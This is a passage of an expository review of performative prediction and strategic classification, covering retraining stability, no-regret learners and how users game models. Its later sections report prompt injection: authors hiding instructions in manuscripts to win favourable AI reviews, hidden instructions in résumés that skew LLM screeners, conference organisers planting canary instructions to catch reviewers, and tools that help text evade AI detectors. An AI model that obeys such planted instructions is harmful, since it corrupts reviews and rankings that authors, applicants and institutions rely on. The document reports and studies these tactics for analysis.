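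Moving only part of the way to the retrained model helps in some of these cases. With a = −1, a developer who goes halfway from 0 to 1 reaches 0.5 immediately and stays there. With a = 1.5, going halfway only slows the growth. Moving partway therefore prevents overcorrection when people's response pushes back against each change, but it doesn't stop the growth when their response pushes in the same direction.

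Another possible remedy is to add a penalty for large parameters, which increases γ and so lowers the ratio. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can eliminate good solutions. In the a = 1.5 case, adding x²/2 to the loss makes each version equal to 0.5 plus 0.75 times the previous one. Retraining then converges to 2, but a model at 2 leads people to produce data at 4, so it is wrong by 2, whereas a model at −2 would have been exactly right.

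Hardt and Mendler-Dünner prove that if any condition of the theorem is dropped, there are cases where retraining never settles. Suppose the model is a number between −1 and 1, the loss is the model times the data, and the data equal ε times the model. For fixed data, the loss is a straight line, so its minimum is at one end of the range. If the model is positive, the data are positive, and retraining moves the model to −1. The data then turn negative, and retraining moves the model to 1. The model keeps jumping between the two ends however small ε is.

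Retraining can converge even when the theorem's conditions are not met. The researchers simulated a lender that retrains on 18,357 credit records while applicants adjust three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining converged in a few rounds when sensitivity was low and diverged when it was high. Only the lowest sensitivity they tried, 0.01, met the condition. They also tested a gentler procedure that adjusts the model by one step each round. It converged at the low sensitivities, although none they tried met its condition. These results suggest that the theorem's conditions are stricter than necessary. They are little evidence of how sensitive real applicants are, because the credit records were real but a formula generated the applicants' responses.

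### Converging on the worst model

When responses are weak (small ε), the stable point is also nearly as good as the optimum. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner prove that the two are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most that the loss can change when an example moves by one unit. When ε is larger but still small enough for retraining to converge, this bound may be so large that the stable point could be far from the optimum.

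Suppose a music service chooses how heavily to promote a new genre, from x = 0 to x = 1. Promotion costs x²/2 and earns x times listeners' interest, and interest is 0.8 times the promotion that listeners have been getting. Full promotion creates interest of 0.8 and makes a profit of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The developer treats interest as fixed at 0.8 and calculates that the most profitable level of promotion is 0.8. Interest then falls to 0.64, the next version promotes at 0.64, and promotion keeps shrinking towards zero with each version.

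The theorem's condition holds throughout, since εβ/γ is 0.8, so retraining converges. It converges to the only stable point, 0, which is the least profitable level available. The bound on the distance to the optimum is 1.6, which is uninformative because the range is only 1 wide.

The developer never sees that its own promotion creates users' interest, so a fall in interest looks like a change in taste. Retraining minimizes the part of the loss that the model controls directly and does not account for the part it affects only through people's behaviour.

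### When no single model is stable

The convergence theorem needs people to respond in proportion. Often a small change in a model flips a decision, and then behaviour jumps.

In an example from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the model is a single forecast between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the forecast is 0.5 or more and 1 otherwise. Drivers might do something like this with a traffic app, avoiding a road when the app forecasts a jam and crowding onto it when the app forecasts a clear run. A forecast of 0 produces an outcome of 1, so the developer retrains and forecasts 1, which produces an outcome of 0. The forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever, each with a squared error of 1, the largest possible.

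No forecast is a stable point here. The optimal forecast is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25, but it causes an outcome of 0, so the next round of retraining would replace it. No finite ε bounds how strongly these drivers respond, because even the smallest change in the forecast across 0.5 moves the outcome from one extreme to the other.

Jumps like this are common wherever someone acts on a threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of Wisconsin public schools, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff get extra help, and actual graduation rates jump at the cutoff. A safety classifier that blocks every request above a certain score probably creates the same kind of jump, since users have a reason to reword a request that was blocked but not one that scored just below the cutoff.

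### Strong responses and hard searches

People can also respond smoothly but strongly, a case between the drivers' sudden reversal and the weak responses covered by the convergence theorem. If the developer limits the parameters to a bounded range and the loss is convex and continuous, a stable point exists at any finite sensitivity. Retraining may not find it, and Anagnostides and colleagues ask whether a better method could.

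Finding a stable point is provably PPAD-hard once εβ/γ is slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows an efficient general method. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium in a game with arbitrary payoffs. An efficient method for finding stable points would also solve that problem, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

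The hard cases begin very close to the point where the convergence theorem stops applying. If the developer tolerates an error of 0.001 in the model's stability, some problems with a ratio of about 1.07 are hard. They are hard although the loss is only half the squared distance, as in the single-number example, and the data are a linear function of the model plus a constant. The difficulty comes from having many parameters, each confined between 0 and 1. Without those limits, the developer would mostly have to solve a set of linear equations.

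Another of their results doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. If the developer learns only by deploying a model and seeing which model it gets by retraining on the resulting data, then in the worst case the number of deployments it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This is true even when the ratio is just above 1, and whatever method the developer uses to choose the next model.

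These results concern problems that the researchers built to be difficult, and real users may respond in simpler ways. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a stable classifier in the standard model of gaming, which they suspect may be easier. They prove that the problem is hard when the developer also sets the costs of gaming, for example through audits and penalties.

### A mixture of versions

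Farina and Perdomo look for a stable mixture of models instead of a single stable model. A mixture chooses among several models at random, and it is stable if no single model would do better on the data that results from using the mixture. They prove that a large family of ordinary training methods produces a stable mixture, however people respond.

The family consists of no-regret learners. Suppose a developer deploys versions θ₁ to θ_T and each version θₜ meets an example zₜ. The regret is

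the sum of ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − the smallest sum of ℓ(zₜ; θ) that any single fixed θ would have had on the same examples.

A learner is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. This must hold for any sequence of examples, including one chosen by an opponent who sees each version of the model before picking the example for it. Several standard methods, such as gradient descent with shrinking steps, are no-regret when the loss is convex.

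The theorem is that if the developer picks one of the T versions at random, each with equal probability, the mixture is stable to within the average regret. For any rival model, the mixture's excess loss over the rival is the average of the T versions' excess losses, each measured on that version's own data. Each version was tried on a fresh example from its own data, so on average the losses the developer saw match the true ones. By the definition of regret, the average excess in the losses the developer saw is at most the average regret. The proof assumes nothing about how D depends on the model, so the result holds however strongly or abruptly people respond.

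One no-regret method resembles repeated risk minimization, but at each round the developer picks the model that would have done best on all the data so far, not just the latest batch. This works if the loss is strongly convex. In the driver example, starting from 0, the successive forecasts are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7, and they approach 0.5. The squared error falls towards 0.25, compared with 1 when the developer used only the latest outcome. The stability comes from mixing forecasts. A coin toss between forecasts of 0.49 and 0.5 is nearly stable, because its average squared error is about 0.255 on the outcomes it causes and no fixed forecast gets below 0.25 on them. A coin toss between 0 and 1 is far from stable, because its error is 1 and a constant forecast of 0.5 would have an error of 0.25.

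Pooling all the data isn't always an improvement. In the cutoff example, a developer who pools stays at 63 for two versions and at 64 for six, because the old data still favour a lower cutoff. The developer takes eleven versions instead of five to reach 65, and admits 77 unqualified people instead of 40 before then.

Deploying a mixture means drawing a model at random for each decision. Farina and Perdomo assume that people respond to the model they actually get. This is reasonable for a student who either receives help or doesn't, but less reasonable for someone who knows that the developer is drawing at random and plans around the odds, or who can keep resubmitting a request until the most lenient model comes up. A mixture of safeguards that is stable under this assumption could do much worse against such a person.

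The theorem is informative even if the developer never draws at random, because it also describes the history of a model that the developer keeps updating. Over a long run, no single fixed model would have done noticeably better on the data that the successive versions caused. Farina and Perdomo extend this to people who respond to the whole history of versions, and to several developers whose models affect the same population. Both extensions matter for products like chatbots, whose users carry over habits from older versions and from competitors.

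Convergence can be slow. In the drivers' example, the proven limit on the gap falls below 0.01 only after about 765 versions. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, the general guarantee improves only with the square root of the number of versions. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give a method that reaches high precision with fewer deployments. It needs roughly d × log(1/α) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and α is the tolerated gap, and they prove that no method can do much better when α is below 1/d. This greatly reduces the number of deployments for a model with ten parameters but is no practical help for one with billions.

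The same paper shows that when εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture its method finds gives a single stable model. This holds even when the ratio is exactly 1, where plain retraining can alternate between models for ever.

Their guarantee requires a convex loss. Suppose people copy the model's number exactly, and the loss is lower the further the model is from them, as for a fashion house that wants to look different from its imitators. With numbers between 0 and 1 and a loss of 1 − (z − θ)², the model always has a loss of 1. But whatever mixture of models the developer uses, moving to one end of the range would have lowered the average loss on the same data by at least 0.25, so no mixture is even approximately stable. It is an open question whether neural network training behaves enough like the convex case for the result to carry over.

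### What regret leaves out

A stable mixture can perform badly. Farina and Perdomo point to worst cases in which stable solutions have the highest possible loss, as with the music service that gradually stopped promoting its new genre.

Regret compares a developer's errors with those of the best fixed cutoff on the scores people actually submitted. If a developer keeps the cutoff at 65 for 100 versions, and five unqualified people raise their scores to 65 each time, it admits 500 unqualified people. No fixed cutoff would have made fewer errors on those scores, so the developer's regret is zero. But if the cutoff had been 70, those people would not have raised their scores, and the developer would have made no errors.

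External regret compares the developer's losses with those of the best fixed model, assuming people's behaviour would stay the same. Stackelberg regret makes the comparison after people have responded to that fixed model. At 65, external regret is 0 and Stackelberg regret is 500.

*Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2019) proves that external regret and Stackelberg regret can conflict badly when people game a classifier. In some worst cases, a developer's external regret per round shrinks to zero while their Stackelberg regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the reverse can also happen. The drivers are an example of the reverse. A developer who always forecasts 0.5 has no Stackelberg regret, since no other fixed forecast does better once drivers respond. But the outcome is then always 0, and a constant forecast of 0 would have been perfect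 on those outcomes, so the external regret grows by 0.25 every round. A developer who minimized external regret would therefore abandon 0.5, even though it is the best fixed forecast.

Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that keeps Stackelberg regret low when people game a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. An ordinary retraining pipeline doesn't measure this regret. It tests each new model on examples that people produced under earlier versions, so the score estimates how the model would do if nobody reacted to it.

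A developer using a cutoff of 65 can find out more only by deploying a cutoff that looks worse on its data. Judged on the data from 65, a cutoff of 66 would make six errors, but in use it makes four. If the developer raised the cutoff anyway and compared the errors each version made in use, the count would fall from five at 65 to none at 70. At 71 the model would reject a qualified person, and the developer would lower the cutoff again.

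That works in an example with one number to adjust, where every step towards the optimum is an improvement. Hardt and colleagues proved that finding the best rule can be NP-hard, so an efficient method that works for all costs is unlikely to exist. Anagnostides and colleagues show that it can be PLS-hard even to find a rule that the developer can't improve by changing its decision about a single kind of applicant. PLS-hard means at least as hard as every problem in a class of local-search problems that has no known efficient general method.

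The known methods for finding a performative optimum make strong assumptions about how people respond. One method that Farina and Perdomo cite assumes that a model changes outcomes but not the features people present, which rules out gaming.

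## Who adapts faster, the developer or the users

The retraining examples so far assume that people finish responding to one version before the developer releases the next. This assumption fits a lender that updates its model once a year better than a company that retrains every few hours while its users take weeks to change their habits. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that relative speed decides which side is the Stackelberg leader, meaning the side whose move the other responds to.

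The running example is a spam filter. If its owner leaves it in place for months, spammers have time to find out what gets past it, so the owner leads and the spammers follow. If the owner instead retrains it every couple of hours and spammers rewrite their messages once a week, the spammers lead. The filter a spammer studied on Monday morning is gone by the afternoon, and the clicks the spammer gets that week depend on how the filter changes in response to the new messages. A sensible spammer therefore picks messages that will produce the most favourable filters.

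Zrnic and colleagues cite a study of Uber drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to detect a shortage and raise fares, and then logged back on.

A developer that updates slowly can use the time to find the performative optimum. It deploys a slightly altered model, waits for people to settle, measures the loss and uses the result to choose the next change. The proof requires the loss after people respond to be convex, and progress can be very slow. The guaranteed average gap from the optimum shrinks with the fourth root of the number of versions, so halving it takes sixteen times as many versions. Waiting alone is not enough, since the developer that got stuck at a cutoff of 65 also let people respond every time.

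### When both sides prefer the users to lead

Moving first can help the developer, as in the cutoff example, where committing to 70 eliminates every error. But Zrnic and colleagues find two standard settings in which both sides do at least as well, and sometimes better, when the users move first.

One is linear regression, which is easiest to follow with a single feature. Suppose the feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and each extra unit of it goes with one extra unit of quality. The developer predicts quality by multiplying the feature by a weight. Every user wants a high prediction and can inflate the feature by up to 2 units without improving their quality.

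| Who leads | Users inflate by | Developer's weight | Rise in users' predictions | Developer's avoidable squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Users | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the developer sets a feature's weight first, users have no reason to limit how much they inflate the feature. The developer expects this and gives the feature little weight. If the developer reacts to the users instead, its best weight after they inflate by m is 1/(1 + m²), so their predictions rise by m/(1 + m²). This gain is largest at m = 1 and shrinks with further inflation. Users therefore stop there, so the developer gets a more informative feature than it would by setting the weight first.

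I would not lean on this result too heavily.

The outcome when users move first depends on whether they act together. If everyone else inflates by 1, a single user who inflates by 2 gains 1 instead of 0.5 and barely affects the weight. Unless users can coordinate, as the Uber drivers did, they will all drift towards 2. The developer will then cut the weight to 0.2, and the outcome will be the same as if the developer had moved first. If the developer could also subtract a constant from every prediction, that would cancel any shift shared by all users, and it wouldn't matter who moved first.

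The other setting is logistic regression, a standard classification method, with only unqualified people changing their features. Any change that raises their scores also raises the developer's loss. A developer who leads must therefore choose a model that can withstand the worst shift against it. One who follows does at least as well, because they can see the actual shift and fit a model to it. In simulations where people could move their features by up to 2 units, both sides did better with the users leading when 10% or 50% of people were qualified. The difference vanished when 90% were qualified, or when people could move by only 1 unit.

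Qualified people stay put in that model, and this matters a great deal. Suppose people in the cutoff example keep the same scores for a year while the developer resets the cutoff daily. The nine unqualified people who score from 51 to 59 each add 10 points, so each score from 61 to 69 now has one of them and one qualified person who hasn't moved. A cutoff of 60 makes nine errors. Any cutoff from 61 to 70 makes ten, because it rejects qualified people who haven't had a reason to raise their scores. The fast developer keeps 60 and admits all nine unqualified people, while a slow one who commits to 70 gives qualified people time to raise their scores and makes no errors.

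Users may also choose strategically how fast they adapt. Zrnic and colleagues note that if both sides prefer to lead, each may slow down to become the leader, and the two might never interact.

### A new version after every person

Online learning is the extreme case of retraining, in which the developer updates the model after each decision. In the strategic form of the problem, each new user knows the current version and responds to it immediately, so the developer still moves first despite updating so often. Frequent updates let the developer learn from every mistake, but some standard methods learn the wrong thing from those mistakes.

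The perceptron is one of the oldest learning algorithms. It accepts a person if a weighted sum of their features is at least zero. After wrongly rejecting someone, it adds their features to the weights, and after wrongly accepting someone, it subtracts them. If some set of weights separates qualified from unqualified people by a positive margin, and nobody manipulates their features, the perceptron makes a limited number of mistakes.

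*The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2020) shows that gaming can make a perceptron cycle through the same weights forever. In its example, people can move their features by a distance of up to 0.5. A qualified person has features (0, −1) and an unqualified person has (−0.5, −1). With weights of (1, 0), the perceptron accepts the qualified person, but the unqualified person can move to (0, −1) and is accepted too. After this mistake, the perceptron subtracts those features, and its weights become (1, 1). The qualified person is now 0.71 from acceptance, too far to move. The perceptron wrongly rejects them, adds the same features back and returns to (1, 0). If the two people keep arriving in turn, it makes a mistake every time, although weights of (1, 0.5) would have classified both correctly.

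The developer can fix this by no longer treating the observed features as a person's original ones. The developer can infer which direction a person would have moved, but not how far. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore update the weights using a substitute point, chosen so that each correction still makes progress, and require the weighted sum to exceed a positive threshold. These changes again limit the number of mistakes. The researchers also give a version that learns how far people can move, but they found cases where their method fails if no weights perfectly separate the original data.

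Halving, another standard learner, keeps a list of candidate rules, follows the majority, and after each mistake removes the rules that were wrong. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2023) shows how it can fail on every decision. Suppose there are ten candidate rules for a loan, each accepting a different certificate, and a qualified applicant could get any one of the ten certificates. Nine of the ten rules reject each certificate, so the majority accepts none of them, and the applicant has no reason to get one and is turned away. But any single rule, used alone, would have led the applicant to get the certificate it required, and would have been right. Halving therefore has no rule to remove, and it rejects the next qualified applicant too.

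The repaired method accepts more readily than a majority vote would. Let Δ be the largest number of changes open to any one person. The method accepts a set of features if at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining rules do, which in this example means accepting all ten certificates. If an unqualified person gets in with one of them, that shows the rule accepting it is wrong. If the method wrongly rejects someone, none of the at most Δ + 1 sets of features within their reach had enough support, so at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the rules must reject all of those sets. Either way, each mistake removes at least that share of the rules.

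If one of the N rules is perfect, this method makes at most (Δ + 2) ln N mistakes, where Δ is the number of possible changes. With ten possible changes and 1,000 rules, the limit is 82 mistakes, compared with 9 for the halving algorithm when nobody games the features.

Ahmadi, Blum and Yang prove that if a learner doesn't randomize, its worst-case number of mistakes must grow with Δ, the largest number of changes available to any one person. Some problems force such a learner to make at least Δ − 1 mistakes even when a perfect rule exists. If the best rule makes 100 mistakes and people have ten possible changes, the learner may make 1,000.

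Choosing each version at random can help, provided that the developer reveals its choice before people respond. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, it helps to keep the choice hidden. People who see only the odds change their features to get the highest chance of acceptance, and the errors can again be a multiple of the best rule's that grows with Δ. People who see the actual rule have no need to change their features if it already accepts them. The developer can therefore occasionally accept everyone, see their original features, and calculate how every candidate rule would have done. A lender might be able to afford this, but it would be hard to justify for a safeguard against dangerous requests.

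The earlier guarantee against an opponent who adapts allowed the excess over the best rule's mistakes to grow roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of people. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) reduces this to √T, the same rate as without gaming. For a million people, ignoring constants and logarithms, the allowed excess falls from about 32,000 mistakes to 1,000. The paper also proves that when a perfect rule exists and the run is long, randomizing doesn't remove the dependence on Δ.

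All these learners find out after each decision whether it was right, and most need to know which changes people can make. Hutton and colleagues cite a proof that without knowing the possible changes, a learner's mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of candidate rules instead of its logarithm. A developer who screens chatbot requests often lacks both kinds of information, because the text may not reveal what users want the answer for, and they can reword a request in countless ways.

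### People who copy what worked

Most users try what they hear worked for a friend rather than working out a best response. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models a population of lenders and a population of borrowers who all behave this way, using replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary biology. A strategy spreads if its payoff is higher than the average in its group, and it spreads faster the larger the difference.

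Each lender is either moderate or strict. Fake information fools moderate lenders. Strict lenders detect it, but they also turn away creditworthy people who haven't made an extra effort to improve their applications. Creditworthy borrowers choose whether to make that effort, which costs 5. Uncreditworthy borrowers choose between faking, which costs 1, and becoming creditworthy, which costs 5. A loan is worth 50 to a borrower. Lenders earn 10 from a loan that the borrower repays and lose 50 from one that fails.

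With equal numbers of both kinds of borrower, every starting mixture the researchers tried led to the same result. All lenders became strict, all creditworthy borrowers made the extra effort, and all the others faked without success. The lenders made no mistakes, but the creditworthy borrowers bore the highest possible burden. The others faked because the model gave them only two options, and the researchers acknowledge that these borrowers would do nothing if the model allowed it.

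If moderate lenders could also detect faking, 96% of starting mixtures led to a much better result, in which lenders were moderate, creditworthy borrowers made no extra effort and the rest really improved. Because perfect detection is a demanding assumption, the researchers also tried a third arrangement. Moderate lenders can still be fooled, but strict ones tell rejected applicants how to qualify and accept those who really improve.

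Most starting mixtures then settled with both strict and moderate lenders present and every borrower making an effort. But when most lenders began as moderate and most uncreditworthy borrowers began by improving, the populations cycled. Moderate lending made faking attractive, losses from faking made lenders stricter, and stricter lending made borrowers improve again. Lenders then relaxed because strict ones were losing creditworthy borrowers who hadn't made the extra effort.

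At the centre of the cycle, 92% of lenders are moderate and 20% of uncreditworthy borrowers fake. Faking saves 4 in effort but forfeits a loan worth 50 from the 8% of lenders who are strict, an average loss of 4, so borrowers gain nothing by switching. Lenders don't gain by switching either, because a moderate lender's losses on fakers equal a strict lender's lost business. The average shares over a full cycle match those at the centre, so the average level of fraud could stay steady even if lenders never stopped changing their policy.

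Faster retraining made things worse for lenders in this model. The researchers went back to lenders who offer no advice, and set the share of creditworthy borrowers at 85% and the profit on a good loan at 20. This gave two possible end states, the strict one and one in which lenders stay moderate and all the uncreditworthy borrowers fake successfully. The second state resulted from 30% of starting mixtures when lenders adapted at the same speed as borrowers, and from 52% when lenders adapted five times as fast.

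The payoffs explain why. Lenders earn 17 per applicant in the strict state and 9.5 in the moderate one. But once all uncreditworthy borrowers are faking, lenders do better by being strict only if more than 56% of creditworthy borrowers make the extra effort. Creditworthy borrowers benefit from that effort only while more than 10% of lenders are strict. If lenders copy each other quickly, they give up strictness before enough creditworthy borrowers are making the effort, and those borrowers then have no reason to make it.

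Couto and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't entirely fit with Zrnic and colleagues' results, and suggest that the difference may come from having many lenders instead of one. The honest borrowers probably matter too. As in the cutoff example, the developer does best only if these borrowers make an effort, and a developer who reacts too quickly never gives them the time or a reason to do so.

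### The four phases of an attack

Abuse teams have little interest in persuading attackers to adjust, and they put a high value on speed. Stein, Chen and Mangla (2011), in *Facebook Immune System*, describe Facebook's defences against phishing, spam and fake accounts at a time when the system made 25 billion checks a day. They divide the contest into four phases:

- **Attack:** nobody has detected the attack, and it runs almost freely.
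- **Detect:** the defender knows about it and is building a response.
- **Defense:** the response works, and the attacker hasn't noticed yet.
- **Mutate:** the attacker has noticed and is looking for a way round.

The attacker controls the first two phases, Attack and Detect, and the defender controls the last two. Each side tries to lengthen its own phases. Facebook shortened Attack with user reports and software that looked for unusual patterns. To shorten Detect, its engineers built a system that could load new rules and models without restarting. Before that, adding a feature often meant pushing code to thousands of machines.

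If an attack runs for ten hours before the defender stops it, and the attacker then needs thirty hours to notice and adapt, the attack is live a quarter of the time. Halving the ten hours or doubling the thirty would cut this to a seventh. But if attacks grow, halving the ten hours is better. An attack that starts with one message and doubles its output every hour sends 1,023 messages in ten hours, while two five-hour attacks send 62 in total. Because of this growth, Stein and colleagues consider it especially important to shorten the phases when an attack is live, and would rather have a less accurate classifier today than a more accurate one tomorrow. Zrnic and colleagues' theory leaves out the harm done before the defender responds, because it assumes that the faster side has time to settle on its best response before the slower side moves again.

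Stein and colleagues chart a phishing attack that grew undetected until its eighth hour as it captured more accounts. Their response reduced it over the following hours. This is weak evidence about how long a modern attacker needs to adapt, because it covers one attack on one company in 2011, and Stein and colleagues say only that the later phases can be short.

Attackers take longer to get around a defense when it relies on features they can't easily change. Phishers could easily vary their wording, but when Facebook began to use the internet addresses they sent from, the phishers had to route their messages through networks of hijacked computers. Addresses don't help detect malware on a victim's own computer, because it sends from the victim's usual address. Facebook found reports from the victim's friends more useful in those cases. HuffPost describes one such malware program, Yahos, which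 kept changing as the company tried to block each new strain.

A defense lasts longer when the attacker can't see it. Facebook could let a suspected phishing account see its own messages while hiding them from everyone else, so that the phisher believed the attack was still working. A chatbot's developer is much less able to hide its defenses, because an attacker who gets a refusal knows immediately that the old method has stopped working.

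## Ordinary users who write for the model or reword refused requests

Phishers adapt to a company's defenses to keep stealing accounts, but many other people adapt to models they are allowed to use, because they want better music recommendations, a job interview or an answer to a harmless question.

### Teaching the recommender

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested what people do when they learn what a recommender bases its choices on. They built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it over two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, they told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to time spent on each song, and told the rest nothing new. The player chose songs at random throughout, so the groups differed only in what they believed.

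People told about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told about listening time. The researchers also told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. This half rated 3.6 more songs than the others and skipped more songs within the first five seconds, presumably to improve the recommendations.

These results probably don't come from participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted, because the listening-time group rated three fewer songs than the group that had heard nothing new, although its instructions didn't mention ratings. The evidence on listening time was weaker. People who heard that it mattered seemed to vary it more from song to song, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

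In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described doing something similar on real platforms. The researchers had ChatGPT sort the answers, and its counts varied a lot, so the figure is rough. Some people "liked" songs they didn't enjoy so they would get more of the same genre. Others ignored songs they did enjoy to avoid getting too many similar ones.

Many of these listeners, unlike the unqualified people in the cutoff example, want the model to judge them correctly, but they can still mislead it. Cen and colleagues point out that a new version might collect more likes because listeners enjoy its choices, or because listeners dislike its choices and are working harder to change them. A company that trains on likes can't tell from the count which explanation is right.

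### Papers written for AI reviewers

Academic authors have more at stake, and many now suspect a language model will read their work. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that 21% of peer reviews at one AI conference in 2025 were probably AI-generated.

Some authors responded by hiding instructions in their manuscripts that asked a model for a favourable review. Superinteressante's *Cientistas ocultam comandos de IA em artigos para obter boas avaliações* traces the trend to a November 2024 social media post in which an Nvidia researcher suggested the tactic as protection against harsh AI reviews. By July 2025, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) had listed 18 preprints with such instructions. Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) describes authors who adopted the practice in response to model-written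 reviews, so at least some saw it as self-defence.

It isn't clear that the early attempts worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a simple test of an instruction from a real preprint. The model did not follow the part telling it to leave out weaknesses, and it would have rated the paper very highly even without the instruction. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, cites later experiments in which hidden instructions did raise ratings, though some models resisted them much better than others.

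In a July 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) called the practice scientific misconduct, even though it had forbidden its reviewers to use language models. It compared this to trying to bribe a reviewer who isn't allowed to take bribes. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* now lets the organisers reject every submission by any author of such a paper, even if some of them didn't know about the instructions.

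There is little evidence on whether authors stopped hiding instructions in their papers. In July 2025, a search of Google Scholar found no hidden instructions in published, peer-reviewed papers. In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported that some had appeared in print, and Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reported that Taylor & Francis had retracted a paper after its authors confirmed inserting one. These reports don't show that the practice grew. Careful authors would delete the instructions before publication, so the known cases probably come from careless ones.

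A ban on hidden instructions still lets authors change how they present their work. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) used an AI reviewer's feedback to rewrite the presentation of papers without changing their methods, data or results. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points on a ten-point scale, whereas scores from repeated reviews of an unchanged paper by the same model typically varied by only 0.10 to 0.28 points. The rewritten papers also scored higher when a different model reviewed them.

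This is gaming in the strict sense, because the reviews described the science as stronger when only the wording had changed. Outside an experiment, gaming is harder to distinguish from real improvement. A clearer account of a paper's limits helps every reader, and an author who revises after AI feedback may both improve the paper and inflate its score.

Such rewriting is cheap. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that an automated rewrite costs about $0.25 a paper. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) reports a method that reworks only the abstract, takes about five minutes and costs $1. It succeeded more than half the time when the first AI review had suggested rejection. Writing that appeals to models doesn't necessarily appeal to people. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, AI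 reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores.

### Reviewers under a rule of their own

ICML also tested whether reviewers who had agreed not to use language models for its 2026 conference kept that promise. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid an instruction in every submitted paper, telling any model that read it to put two particular phrases in its review. They drew each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, so an honest reviewer would almost never write both by chance.

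The organisers found the phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed to the ban. They rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers. The method had been public for almost the whole review period, and Agarwal and colleagues say it wasn't difficult to get around. The count is a minimum because it misses anyone who removed the instruction or rewrote the model's answer. Still, hundreds of people made no effective attempt to adapt, although it would have been easy and being caught could get their papers rejected. Models that assume everyone finds the best response would have predicted that almost no one would be caught.

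Reviewers may adapt by the next round. argmin's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a critical account of the operation, predicts that reviewers will check for such marks next year before they give a paper to a chatbot. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, adopted a similar method for 2026, and some reviewers noticed the instructions during the review period. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes one who at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text. He withdrew the objection after finding similar text in a second paper.

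He mistook an organiser's trap for an author's cheating, and he could not have told which it was from the text alone.

### Résumés that suit the screener

Job applicants who expect a model to read their résumés face a similar choice. In *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, Schneier (2025) calls hidden text in manuscripts an obvious extension of hidden text in résumés.

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests that varied how many candidates hid instructions in their résumés and how good those candidates were compared with their rivals. The instructions distorted the ranking most when candidates were similar in quality and few of them hid instructions. As more candidates did so, the screener's choices followed quality more closely again, although weaker candidates still sometimes ranked above stronger ones.

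The benefit of a hidden instruction fades as more applicants use it. Suppose ten equally good applicants compete for one interview, and the instruction always puts a résumé ahead of those that lack it. The first applicant to use it raises their chance from 10% to 100%. If five use it, each has a 20% chance, and if all ten do, each is back at 10%. But anyone who then stops has no chance, so applicants may keep using it even though none of them is better off than if nobody did.

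Job applicants can also gain an advantage without trying to deceive anyone. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes simulated screening in which a model chose among ten résumé summaries at a time. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B each favoured their own summaries over human-written ones across occupations. An applicant who asks a popular chatbot for help may therefore write for the screening model by accident. If the employer switched to another company's model, the advantage would probably pass to people who use that company's chatbot.

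Both studies simulated hiring, so they don't show how real applicants change their résumés when an employer changes its screener, or how long that takes.

### Text that passes for human

Software that estimates whether a model wrote a text gives people a reason to hide that they used one, particularly when the penalty is severe. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) said it would reject papers submitted for 2026 that used language models extensively without disclosing it.

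Tools that rewrite AI text to get past detectors appeared soon after the detectors did. *DAMAGE* (2025) credits their spread to a Google study showing that a paraphrasing model could evade detection while largely keeping a text's meaning. It also audited 19 such tools and found that many existing detectors failed on their output.

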